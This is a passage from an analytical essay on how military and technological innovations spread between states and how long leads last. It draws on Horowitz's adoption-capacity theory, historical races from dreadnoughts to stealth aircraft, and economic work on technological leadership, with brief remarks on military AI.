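The first factor is how broadly a military defines its main task, which Horowitz judges from internal documents. A navy that sees its task as controlling the sea can replace battleships with aircraft without changing that task, but a navy that sees its task as winning gun battles between large ships would have to abandon it to make the same switch.

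Horowitz's second indicator is experimentation, which he measures from budgets. Total research spending would be a poor measure, because a military can spend heavily on small improvements to the previous major weapon.

The third is the age of the organisation. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Horowitz expects organisations to become more rigid as they age and the groups inside them learn to defend their shares of the budget. He counts age from the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost, because he assumes that such shocks clear away old arrangements. An army that last lost a major war in 1918 would thus be 20 years old in 1938, while one that last lost in 1815 would be 123, regardless of when each was founded.

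Horowitz uses the organizational capital of the first state to adopt an innovation as an estimate of how much the innovation requires. Larsen calls this flawed, though still useful for comparison. If the first adopter is unusually flexible, an easy innovation will look hard to adopt. The requirement may also fall over time as others learn how the first adopter did it.

### Four combinations

The table combines Horowitz's predictions with Larsen's reading of which states are likely to adopt successfully.

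| What the innovation requires | Who adopts | Speed of spread | First mover's advantage | Effect on the balance of power | Horowitz's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little money, little reorganisation | Many states | Fast | Smaller | Brief | Chemical warfare |
| Little money, much reorganisation | Flexible actors, including small ones | Medium | Fairly large | May shift against existing powers | Napoleonic warfare, blitzkrieg, suicide terrorism |
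| Much money, little reorganisation | Rich states | Medium | Fairly small, except in extreme cases | Tends to strengthen existing powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Much money, much reorganisation | Very few | Slow | Larger | Large and lasting | Carrier warfare |

Each prediction depends on who could copy the leader. Almost any industrial state could produce poison gas and use it from existing positions, so the first user soon faced enemies who used it too. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain released it at Loos five months later.

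When an innovation costs a lot but fits existing habits, all the rich states can adopt it but the poor ones can't. The leader's advantage over other rich states is therefore fairly short-lived, while the gap between rich and poor states widens.

Innovations that are cheap but disruptive put the strongest states at a disadvantage. These states have the most to unlearn, because their organisations developed around the methods that made them strong. Napoleon's mass armies are an example. Archduke Charles tried to introduce similar reforms in Austria but couldn't complete them, partly because mobilising the population might have threatened the regime.

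If an innovation is expensive and disruptive, a rival needs both money and flexibility to adopt it, and few rivals have both. The first mover then keeps its advantage longest and has the best chance of turning it into political power.

These predictions rank leads by length but don't give a number of years, so "slow" could mean ten years or fifty. They also apply only after an innovation's first convincing demonstration, so they leave out any lead the inventor had while still experimenting.

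States that don't adopt a military innovation can counter it with something cheaper, ally with the leader or with another state that is likely to catch up, or become neutral. Horowitz expects the worst mistakes from major powers that lack the capacity to adopt, because their leaders may try anyway in the hope of keeping their old rank.

Larsen concedes that the theory is nearly circular when applied to a single state, since it then amounts to predicting that states able to adopt an innovation will do so. The theory also explains little about why a state would want an innovation. Both weaknesses matter in the cases below, where it is often unclear whether a state failed to copy the leader or did not want to.

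### The all-big-gun battle fleet

Battleships built around 1900 usually carried four large guns and many smaller ones. HMS Dreadnought, which the British navy brought into service in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns and turbine engines, so it could outrun older battleships and outshoot them at long range. The new type was extremely expensive and required changes in training, such as in mathematics for gunnery officers, but the fleet's purpose was still to fight other large ships with guns.

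Ten other states had such a battleship by the end of 1914.

| Year | States whose first all-big-gun battleship entered service |
|---|---|
| 1906 | Britain |
| 1909 | Germany |
| 1910 | United States, Brazil |
| 1912 | Japan, Austria-Hungary |
| 1913 | Italy, Spain, France |
| 1914 | Argentina, Russia |

Germany's first all-big-gun battleship entered service in October 1909, two years and ten months after Britain's Dreadnought. That lead may exaggerate how far ahead British thinking was. The American Congress had authorised two all-big-gun ships in March 1905, seven months before work on Dreadnought began, and Japan had started one but lacked enough 12-inch guns to complete it as planned. Britain came first partly because it built quickly. Dreadnought entered service 14 months after its keel was laid, compared with 26 months for Germany's Nassau.

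States that lacked the industry to build dreadnoughts could buy them. Brazil ordered its first from a British yard and had it only three months after Germany had its own, and Argentina bought from the United States. But owning the most modern ship in the world did not give Brazil a modern navy. In November 1910, Brazilian crews mutinied against flogging and turned their guns toward Rio de Janeiro.

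The First World War stopped or delayed some states' attempts to acquire dreadnoughts. The Ottoman Empire paid for two from British yards, but Britain seized both in August 1914. Chile ordered one in 1911, but Britain took it over during the war and Chile received it only in 1920. The Netherlands drew up plans for a dreadnought fleet but dropped them when the war came.

According to a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that Dreadnought eventually helped Germany gain on Britain. The new type was so much better that it devalued all older battleships, and Britain had far more of them. Suppose a leading navy has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20, and a new type makes them nearly worthless. The leader builds four new ships a year, and the rival starts three years later and builds three a year. When the rival starts building, the leader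 is 12 new ships ahead, compared with its earlier lead of 20 old ones.

| Years after the first new ship | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0 | – |
| 6 | 24 | 9 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 9 | 36 | 18 | 2 to 1 |
| 12 | 48 | 27 | 1.8 to 1 |

After the leader innovates, its rival is worse off than before for nine years and better off afterwards. A leader can therefore weaken its long-run position by innovating, much as a monopolist's new product takes sales from its old one. Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany in 1914, however, because it kept building more of them.

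The result fits only loosely with Horowitz's prediction that expensive innovations strengthen existing powers. The prediction holds if "existing powers" means rich industrial states as a group, which includes Germany. But it doesn't identify which of those states will gain, which is what matters in a race between two of them.

The British navy had more trouble adopting torpedo boats and submarines. Admiral John Fisher, who had promoted Dreadnought, also wanted to defend Britain with flotillas of them, but he couldn't move the navy away from big-gun ships. Flotillas were cheaper than battleships but threatened the skills and career paths on which the navy's dominance rested. The contrast supports Horowitz because the same organisation, with the same money, adopted Dreadnought but resisted flotillas. Doubts about untested weapons could also explain some of the resistance, since it wasn't clear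 how dangerous submarines were until 1914.

### Aircraft carriers

Britain also led in naval aviation. Aircraft from HMS Furious carried out the first successful carrier air strike in July 1918 (*How They Got Planes On Ship*, Invention & Technology). HMS Argus, the first carrier with an unobstructed flight deck, entered service that September.

The United States and Japan followed Britain with aircraft carriers of their own within about four years. In 1919 the American navy's General Board, which advised on policy and ship design, declared aircraft an essential part of the fleet. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* says that the first American carrier, USS Langley, made no major improvements on British designs and was used mainly to try out tactics.

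| State | First carrier in service | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1918 | Led early and then fell behind. Had no large carriers for conventional aircraft after 1979, and introduced a new class for vertical-landing jets in 2017 |
| United States | March 1922 | Has had by far the largest carrier force since the Second World War |
| Japan | December 1922 | Used six carriers together at Pearl Harbor in 1941 and lost its carrier force during the war |
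| France | 1927 | Had one slow, converted battleship before the war and purpose-built carriers from 1961 |
| Germany | None | Launched Graf Zeppelin in 1938 and never completed it |
| Italy | None before 1945 | Began to convert an ocean liner in 1941 and never completed it |
| Soviet Union | 1975, for vertical take-off aircraft | Relied mainly on submarines and missiles |
| China | 2012 | Had three carriers by the end of 2025 |

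Britain's lead in building aircraft carriers lasted three and a half years, until USS *Langley*. It lost its lead in using them largely for institutional reasons. In 1918 the government put all military aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, which, according to Naval Gazing's *Carrier Design and Organizational Structure* (2024), cared mostly about the direct use of air power and underfunded naval aviation. The navy regained full control of its aircraft only in 1939. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* likewise finds that the British, American and Japanese navies had similar technological opportunities between the wars but differed in how well their institutions could use them.

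Japan is the best evidence that organisation mattered separately from wealth. Its economy was far smaller than those of the other leading naval powers, and it tried to compensate with quality and innovation, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Passing the Baton*. Japanese officers were already considering aircraft for naval war in 1909. In December 1941 Japan sent six carriers across the Pacific to attack a fleet in harbour. Britain had invented the carrier but had never attempted such an attack on that scale. Italy's failure also had causes besides money and shipyards. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed it 60,000 tons of carriers, but its leaders believed aircraft based on the Italian mainland would be enough.

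After the war, carriers spread to more states than carrier warfare did. Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, India, Argentina and Brazil all operated British-built light carriers, but none of them could fight a distant war with several large carriers at once. Horowitz finds that the cost and difficulty of carrier warfare led more states than in earlier naval races to give up, side with the United States or look for ways to sink carriers. Submarines and anti-ship missiles became a far more common response than imitation.

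The American lead in large-scale carrier operations has lasted for more than 80 years, far longer than any estimate for civilian products in the studies of imitation. But it is weaker evidence for a lasting monopoly than it looks. Britain had fleet carriers fighting alongside the Americans in 1945, and France has operated carriers with catapults since 1961, so the United States led in the scale of its carrier force but was never the only state with the capability. The Soviet Union, its main rival during those decades, spent its money on countering carriers, so nobody knows how long it would have needed to match the American fleet if it had tried from the start. Throughout the period, a carrier fleet was also of little use for dominating a state that had nuclear weapons.

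### Nuclear weapons and suicide bombing

Nuclear weapons are Horowitz's main example of an innovation that is expensive but requires little reorganisation of the armed forces. Even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted about four years.

Horowitz tested the argument with a survival model, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. The model estimates the chance that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year, based on the state's characteristics. States that had not acquired them by the end of the study period stay in the data as right-censored cases.

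Horowitz concludes that cost has always limited the spread of nuclear weapons but that the limit has loosened. The price fell as information leaked out and more scientists gained nuclear experience. A state can also pay gradually, because a small arsenal that arrives late is still highly relevant, whereas half an aircraft carrier is useless. For example, if a programme costs 20 billion dollars and a government is willing to spend 1% of national income on it each year, only states with a national income of at least 200 billion dollars can pay for it within ten years. Over twenty years, the threshold falls to 100 billion.

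Many states that could have built nuclear weapons chose American protection instead. The small number of nuclear powers therefore makes catching up with the first state look harder than it is.

Suicide bombing tests the other half of the theory. It costs very little, but Horowitz argues that it demands a lot from an organisation, which must find people willing to kill themselves and loses trained members with every attack. In a group with many layers of decision-making, more people can object. This would explain why older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never adopted the tactic as Horowitz defines it, while al-Qaeda did. Al-Qaeda had no established methods to protect, and it sent members to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had pioneered the tactic.

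Horowitz's statistical analysis covers 233 terrorist groups, of which 41 used suicide attacks and 192 did not. He found that younger organisations were more likely to adopt the tactic, as his theory predicts. Including the 192 improved on earlier work, such as that of the political scientist Robert Pape, who linked suicide bombing to foreign occupation. A commenter on Duck of Minerva's *Time to Put Dying to Win Out to Pasture* (2013), evidently Horowitz, points out that Pape had looked only at groups that used the tactic. The commenter says that occupation was unrelated to suicide bombing when the other groups were included.

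### The dispute over age and motive

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who also wrote the study of why modern weapons are hard to imitate, challenged this result in 2014. In *The spread of military innovations*, they conclude that the case no longer supports adoption-capacity theory once they correct problems in the research design. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they answered him in *Authors' Response*, which sets out three objections together with his replies.

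Their most damaging objection is that Horowitz calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that began in 1983 and disbanded a year later therefore has an age of 23, the same as one that had been active the whole time. This measure does not show how rigid a group had become.

That matters because suicide bombing was much more familiar in 2003 than in 1983. In a hypothetical example, 100 groups form in 1983 and another 100 in 2001, and all are active for five years. Each of the earlier groups has a 1% chance per year of adopting the tactic, because there are few examples to copy, while each of the later groups has a 5% chance. About 5 of the earlier groups and 23 of the later ones will adopt it. Horowitz's measure gives the earlier groups an age of 23 and the later ones an age of 5, so youth appears to cause adoption,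 even though both sets faced the choice at the same ages. In the real data, 18 of the 41 adopters began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of them may have formed because their founders wanted to carry out suicide attacks.

Horowitz answered that a group's founding date should be compared with the first appearance of suicide attacks in 1981, since groups that formed earlier had already settled into other methods. He also ran new tests that accounted for when groups stopped operating and left out those that had ended before 1987. Gilli and Gilli welcome these tests but argue that they still can't distinguish flexible groups from groups that formed when the tactic had become common. Their objection seems right. A better test would compare young and old groups active in the same year against the same enemy.

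They also argue that size would be a better measure of rigidity than age, because management research on disruptive innovation is largely about big firms. In their tests, larger groups were either no less likely or more likely to adopt suicide attacks, contrary to what they would expect if large organisations were less flexible. Horowitz called size theoretically irrelevant and criticised their categories, one of which runs from 100 members to 1,000. But in a footnote to his own article, he had suggested that size might reduce the adoption of disruptive innovations and said that data to test this were lacking. When he tested other size categories, his results were much like theirs.

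The third objection is that Horowitz may have mistaken a lack of motive for inability. He assumed that all terrorist groups had reason to consider suicide attacks because they were always in danger of extinction, but some may have had no use for the tactic. Gilli and Gilli propose that groups turn to suicide attacks when ordinary attacks can't reach well-protected targets. They measured protection by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers in the enemy's army. Groups that faced more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide attacks. With this measure included, the effect of organizational age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

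Horowitz objected that tanks don't guard police stations or buses and that the data on armoured vehicles end in 2001, just before suicide attacks became most common. Gilli and Gilli answer that 64.5% of suicide attacks struck security targets and 12.2% political ones, leaving 23.3% against civilians. These figures are consistent with their explanation, but they are weaker evidence than they seem without the same breakdown for non-suicide attacks, which might hit security and political targets just as often. Gilli and Gilli acknowledge that their measure of protection is imperfect but say it is the best available.

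They have shown that the data don't establish Horowitz's explanation, not that it is false. They accept that organizational problems slow the spread of other innovations, and have argued this about armed drones. But their point about motive also applies to leads between states. States, like firms, may be able to copy an innovation but see no reason to, so a long period without imitation is weak evidence of how long a lead would survive a serious challenge.

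### Great innovations as a sample

Horowitz chose his four main cases from a list of 22 candidates since 1800. The list is not suitable for calculating the average length of a lead, because many of its entries, such as medical advances, fortifications and total industrialised war, have no clear first user and no date on which a second state caught up.

Dates are available for some of the others. The table shows the time until a second state had or used the same kind of weapon.

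| Innovation | First state | Second state | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale use of poison gas | Germany, April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 | 5 months |
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| Carrier with a full flight deck | Britain, September 1918 | United States, March 1922 | 3 years 6 months |
| Nuclear weapons | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | About 4 years |

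The order fits Horowitz's theory fairly well, with the cheap and easy innovation at the top. The last three intervals are also close to the roughly three years that imitators of civilian products typically needed. This is weak evidence, however, because there are only four cases, the same few great powers recur, and the American interval for carriers ends with an experimental ship.

It is also unclear which measure to use. One option is how often a leader stayed decades ahead in using an innovation. This happened in only one of Horowitz's four main cases, carrier warfare. That is a rate of 25%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 5% to 70%, so four cases are too few to show whether such leads are rare or normal.

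The larger problem is that these innovations are on the list because historians consider them important. A new weapon tends to earn that reputation by changing who wins wars, which is less likely if rivals match it within months. The list is therefore likely to contain too many long leads. It also leaves out most of the inventions that brought their inventors nothing, like the five French firsts. But some forgotten weapons must have had very long leads because nobody thought they were worth copying. Including them would raise the average lead, but those leads are irrelevant to the risk of domination. Strategic bombing is a similar case, since it spread slowly partly because many states doubted that it worked.

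To calculate a proper base rate, researchers would need to apply something like Golder and Tellis's archival method to every new type of weapon, and count each lead as over once a rival had an equivalent or had deployed an effective counter. Until someone collects such data, Horowitz's cases are more useful for showing what makes a lead longer or shorter than for estimating how long leads usually last.

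### What Horowitz expects from AI

Horowitz first applied these ideas to AI at length in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 article in the Texas National Security Review. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a particular weapon. He expected military uses of AI to spread quickly and leave the first mover with little lasting advantage if they stayed close to commercial uses. Uses that only armed forces need would spread more slowly.

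Under the 2010 theory, commercial software that costs little to copy has low financial intensity. If armed forces must also reorganise to benefit from AI, it belongs in the same group as Napoleonic warfare and blitzkrieg. Such innovations spread at a medium speed and give a fairly large advantage to the first state to reorganise, which is often not the strongest. A country could then lead by a few months in the technology but by many years in its use. It could also have the better technology and still fall behind, as Britain did with carriers.

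This classification depends on followers being able to adopt AI cheaply, which is uncertain for the most advanced systems. If a rival has to buy huge numbers of specialised chips and train a comparable model itself, the unit cost is high. Financial intensity would then be medium even with commercial uses, and fewer states could follow. A rival that can download or steal a finished model avoids much of that expense.

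Horowitz's more recent work deals mostly with adoption and rules. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, he says that around 40 militaries have deployed weapons with some autonomy since the early 1980s. One example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles without a person choosing each target. This older kind of automation has spread widely without giving anyone a monopoly, though it had four decades to spread. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that autonomous weapons and the safety of frontier AI are different problems. Evidence about how fast armies adopt autonomous weapons is therefore a weak guide to who could keep control of frontier AI.

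Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, asked whether the American military was holding itself back. By August 2026, lack of access, at least, was no longer the obstacle. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal platform for generative AI went from order to launch in 54 days and had 1.7 million active users after roughly six months, more than 42% of the department's personnel. Those figures don't show whether any unit fights differently as a result. Also in August 2026, Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected AI to spread less easily beyond intelligence analysis and decision support, especially into autonomous drones and other physical systems.

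## Dated technology races and the turnover of leading countries

The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's tests closely, so their technology races are better dated than most of the innovations Horowitz studied. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the years when various countries acquired fission bombs, fusion bombs, intercontinental missiles, missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and the ability to launch satellites and people into space. Years are too coarse for a close race (both superpowers first sent a person into space in 1961), so the table below uses months where possible. It also adds stealth aircraft, which are designed to evade radar.

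### Seven races

| Capability | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion weapon, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 |
| Intercontinental missile, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
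| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 |
| Multiple-warhead missile in service | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 60 |
| Stealth aircraft in service | United States, October 1983 | China, September 2017 | 407 |

The median gap is 15 months, but the mean is 78 months because stealth accounts for three-quarters of the total.

Two of the short gaps end with achievements that didn't match the leader's. The first American in space made a 15-minute flight that didn't reach orbit, whereas Yuri Gagarin had circled the Earth. John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962, 10 months after Gagarin. The Soviet fusion device of 1953 had a simpler design than the American one and was far less powerful. The Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage weapon of the American kind until November 1955, 37 months after the American test. Correcting both gaps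 raises the median from 15 months to 37, about as long as imitators of civilian products typically needed.

The winner of the missile race can depend on the milestone chosen. The Soviet Union was 15 months ahead in test flights, but the two countries had missiles ready for use within months of each other, and the United States was arguably first.

Stealth took so long partly because nobody else was trying. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis by an American intelligence officer at the US Air Force's Air University, explains why most aircraft designers thought the idea hopeless. The distance at which a radar detects an aircraft depends on the fourth root of its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves:

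detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section reduces the range at which radar can detect it by only 16%. To cut the range to a tenth, designers had to shrink the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. Lockheed found a way in the 1970s, with help from the published work of a Soviet physicist, and the Pentagon then kept even the programme's existence secret. Rivals had no reason to spend money on a problem they believed nobody could solve. The Soviet Union spent its money on air defences, and China began developing a stealth fighter only in the early 2000s. China then took about 15 years to catch up, which is still much longer than any other gap in the table.

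The table includes only races with a second finisher, so it leaves out races that no one else joined or that the follower abandoned. The United States landed people on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Union abandoned its own programme, and no other country has landed people there in the 57 years since. Adding this race as "at least 687 months" raises the corrected median from 37 months to 43. The mean then has no definite value, because nobody knows when the lead will end.

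The seven races are also not fully independent, because six of them involve the same two countries. Both were unusually rich, hostile to each other and willing to spend almost anything to keep up. Truman's first question about the hydrogen bomb was whether the Soviet Union could build one, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that there was no choice but to go ahead. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet programme. A leader whose rivals are poorer or less determined might stay ahead for longer.

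### The American nuclear monopoly

From 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It also had by far the largest economy. Brow uses an index of national capability that combines military, industrial and population figures. On that index, the United States held 38% of the world total at the end of the war, while the Soviet Union held about 12% in 1946. If a four-year lead in a major weapon were enough for a decisive strategic advantage, the United States would have been well placed to gain one.

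While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not come close to dominating the Soviet Union. In those years, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States built its first bomb long before it had a useful number of them. According to declassified government figures, it had two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, so for about half of its monopoly it had no more than 13. Each early bomb also took a team of specialists about two days to assemble.

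The atomic bombs were also hard to deliver. At first only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet targets. The B-36, which began to enter service in 1948, could fly much farther, but both bombers were slow compared with the jet fighters of the time. The United States sent B-29s to Britain in July 1948 as a warning over Berlin, but the planes were unmodified and could not carry an atomic bomb.

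In May 1949, near the end of the American monopoly on atomic weapons, a committee of U.S. officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that a successful attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

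American officials considered ways to make their nuclear monopoly last. Some senior officials wanted to strike any country that tried to build a bomb, but the Truman administration rejected this. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. Bostrom discusses a harsher option, in which the United States would have built up its arsenal and then threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme.

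There were moral and political objections to starting another war, and the United States also had less reason to hurry because many officials overestimated how long its nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected it to last at least 20 years. As late as 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and skilled people to build a bomb. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos, where the first bombs were designed, had made a more accurate forecast in September 1945, when they said that other countries could probably build one within a few years. The government learned that the monopoly was over only in September 1949, when an American aircraft picked up traces of a Soviet nuclear explosion.

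Soviet spies shortened the American lead in atomic weapons. Brow reports that Soviet scientists learned about plutonium through the physicist Klaus Fuchs early in 1943, more than two years before the bombing of Nagasaki revealed it to the world. He thinks the Soviet Union would have built an atomic bomb without spies, but later.

A longer delay might have mattered a great deal because American production was accelerating. By the end of 1952 the United States had more than 800 bombs. If the CIA's estimate had been right, the monopoly would have lasted eight years instead of four, and the arsenal at the end of it would have been at least five times as large. The case is good evidence that four years was not enough with the production and aircraft of the 1940s, but it leaves open whether eight would have been.

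The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, but the United States kept a large lead in weapons for more than a decade. Brow argues that the American advantage ended with the monopoly, since each side could then hope to destroy the other. That is true of the technological lead, but in 1949 the Soviet Union had tested only one device and could hardly have threatened American cities. In 1960 the United States still had 3,127 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 354, a ratio of nearly nine to one, and even that did not let it dictate terms.

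Brow also credits the monopoly with giving American leaders the confidence to defend Western Europe and resist the Soviet blockade of Berlin. That seems plausible, although we can't know what Truman would have done without the bomb. If Brow is right, the monopoly was valuable for deterrence, which is far less than domination.

### Brow's three cases

In his thesis, Brow compared three technological leads to learn how long such a lead could be expected to last. He wrote it because the Pentagon had started another expensive search for a technological edge in 2014.

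| Technology | Leader | Length of the advantage | What ended it, according to Brow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Britain over Germany | About nine months in 1940 | Germany built an effective warning system |
| Atomic weapons | United States over the Soviet Union | Four years | The first Soviet test |
| Stealth aircraft | United States over all rivals | Mid-1980s to 2002 | Chinese and Russian defences against American forces |

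Radar is the most instructive of the three because Britain had the worse equipment. German radars of the late 1930s used shorter wavelengths and were more accurate than Chain Home, the British network. But Britain feared a repeat of the air raids of the First World War, and it connected its radar stations to a central command that could send fighters where they were needed, while each German unit relied on its own radars. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship.

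German intelligence underestimated the British system because it expected the British to have made the same choices as Germany. In the summer of 1939 a German airship flew along the coast to listen for radar, but its receivers were tuned to the short wavelengths Germany used. When others detected the 12-metre signals from Chain Home, the German general responsible could not believe that anyone would use them for radar.

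Brow concludes from these cases that the two most important conditions are whether a state fits the technology into a strategy and whether the political situation is unstable. He treats scientific and industrial capacity as a requirement for competing at all, and thinks secrecy adds only a little time. He also thinks a lead over a weak state can last for decades, but a lead over a rival of similar strength will be short. His general answer to how long an advantage lasts is "it depends", which he calls unsatisfying.

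The lengths of the three leads can't be compared because each lead ends by a different rule. If all three had ended when a rival had equivalent technology, the lead in stealth would have lasted 34 years and Britain would have had no lead in radar. Some of the dates are also arbitrary. Historians usually date the Battle of Britain from July to October 1940, which is under four months, not nine. For stealth, 2002 is when a Washington think tank first published papers on Chinese and Russian strategies for keeping American forces out, but nobody showed then that such strategies could defeat stealth aircraft.

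Three cases are also too few to rank four causes. The United States kept stealth secret, combined it with precision-guided bombs and then saw its main rival collapse, and any of these could explain why the lead lasted. The measure of industrial capacity, which counts steel, energy use and people, is a poor guide to who can build a stealth aircraft. It scores the Soviet Union above the United States throughout the 1980s, even though Brow writes that the Soviet economy could not keep up with Western technology then.

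### Cardwell's law

Countries can lead in technology as a whole for much longer than they lead in any one weapon. Human Progress quotes the British historian Donald Cardwell's observation that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period." The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law. His version, in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law*, adds the condition that the society is "left on its own".

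*Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992) explains why creativity might not last. A new technology makes some people's skills and equipment worthless. These people often know one another and can organise, while the benefits are spread thinly among consumers who can't. The losers can seldom stop an innovation in the market, so they turn to laws, guild rules, strikes or violence. In 1551, for instance, England outlawed the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, and Parliament repealed the law only in 1809.

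Successful innovators can become the next group to resist change. Guilds of scribes opposed the printing press in the 1460s and soon lost. The printers then formed guilds, which were much better at preventing improvements. In 1772 the printers of Basel used the law to stop a man from building a heavier press with metal parts. A country that has led for a long time will have many such groups, so on this theory its lead should become less secure with age. The leapfrogging model also predicts that leading countries will be overtaken, but the cause in that model is their high wages and experience with old methods.

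Competition between states weakens this resistance. VoxEU describes how European rulers who suppressed new ideas risked losing their cleverest subjects to a neighbour. But India and the Middle East were also politically divided for much of their history and had no comparable growth, so rivalry alone was not enough. If the argument is right, a group of competing countries can stay creative for centuries while the lead passes from one to another.

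Cardwell's law, as he stated it, is almost impossible to disprove, because any period can count as "historically short". Testing it requires a measure of creativity and a specific time limit in years. *The Technological Activity and Competition in the Middle Ages and Modern History* provides a starting point by counting major inventions in each country between 1400 and 1900, mostly from a published chronology of science and technology. It includes only inventions put to use within a century, which excludes Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines.

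Italy and Germany were the first to lead the West in major inventions. Britain then produced more than any other Western country from the second half of the seventeenth century until the first half of the nineteenth, a lead of nearly 200 years. If leading means producing more than all the others combined, its lead lasted only about 50 years. By 1880–1900 Britain's share had fallen to about 10%, and the United States had taken first place.

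Neither figure confirms the law, since leadership would change hands even if nothing weakened old leaders. Suppose five countries were equally inventive and chance picked the leader each half-century. A country that led in one half-century would have a (1/5)³, or 0.8%, chance of also leading in the next three, as Britain did. By this very crude benchmark, the British lead was surprisingly long.

A proper test would check whether the yearly chance of losing first place rises as a lead gets older. That requires many leads, and five centuries of European history contain only a few. Researchers could get more by following leadership in separate industries, or by comparing isolated societies with those that had strong competitors. To test the mechanism, they would also have to measure whether opposition to new technology grows before a leader falls behind.

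The evidence that countries lose their lead because of resistance to new technology is mixed, even for Britain. Mokyr notes that Britain went from the workshop of the world to a follower within two generations, and he thinks that growing resistance from unions and an education system hostile to technology contributed. But resistance was also strong in countries that were overtaking Britain. In Germany, where the car was invented, blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors campaigned against it, and by 1914 Germany made and owned far fewer cars than France or Britain. Mokyr acknowledges that the effects of resistance are hard to measure and does not claim that it was the main cause of Britain's decline.

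### Adoption instead of invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely, even if another country invented it. Counting inventions may therefore be the wrong way to judge which country is ahead. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, is one that many industries can use and keep improving. The gains take decades to appear because each industry has to reorganise around the technology.

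Ding contrasts this with the more common view that a country rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated synthetic dyes and had some of the world's best chemists, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, and to a broad system for training ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding argues that it did not because American firms in many more industries learned to use computers well.

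Ding's argument is consistent with Horowitz's finding that being first with a weapon often matters less than reorganising to use it. Its main weakness is that it relies on only three cases, all industrial revolutions. Wide adoption can also be a result of wealth rather than only a cause. Ding studies economic growth over several decades, so he doesn't rule out that a short lead in a particular capability could have a sudden military effect.

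If Ding is right, a short technological lead is a poor predictor of which country will become more powerful. A country that gets a general-purpose technology two years after its rival but spreads it through its economy ten years sooner will probably gain more from it.

### ASPI's research rankings

The most recent large change of leader is in scientific research. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank backed by the Australian government, ranks countries in fields such as advanced batteries, drones and machine learning. It counts each country's papers among the 10% most cited in the field over five years.

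China led in three of 64 fields in 2003–2007 and in 57 of them in 2019–2023, according to Asia Times. So at least 54 fields, or 84%, changed leader in less than twenty years. ASPI's latest edition covers 74 fields, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* in The Strategist (March 2026). China led in 69 of them in 2021–2025, up from 66 a year earlier. The three it gained, all from the United States, were natural language processing, genetic engineering and nuclear medicine.

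These numbers seem to offer a large sample of leads that ended. Of the 61 fields that China did not lead at the start, it led all but seven about 16 years later. If each lead had ended independently at a steady rate, half would have been gone after

16 × ln(0.5) / ln(7/61) = 5.1 years

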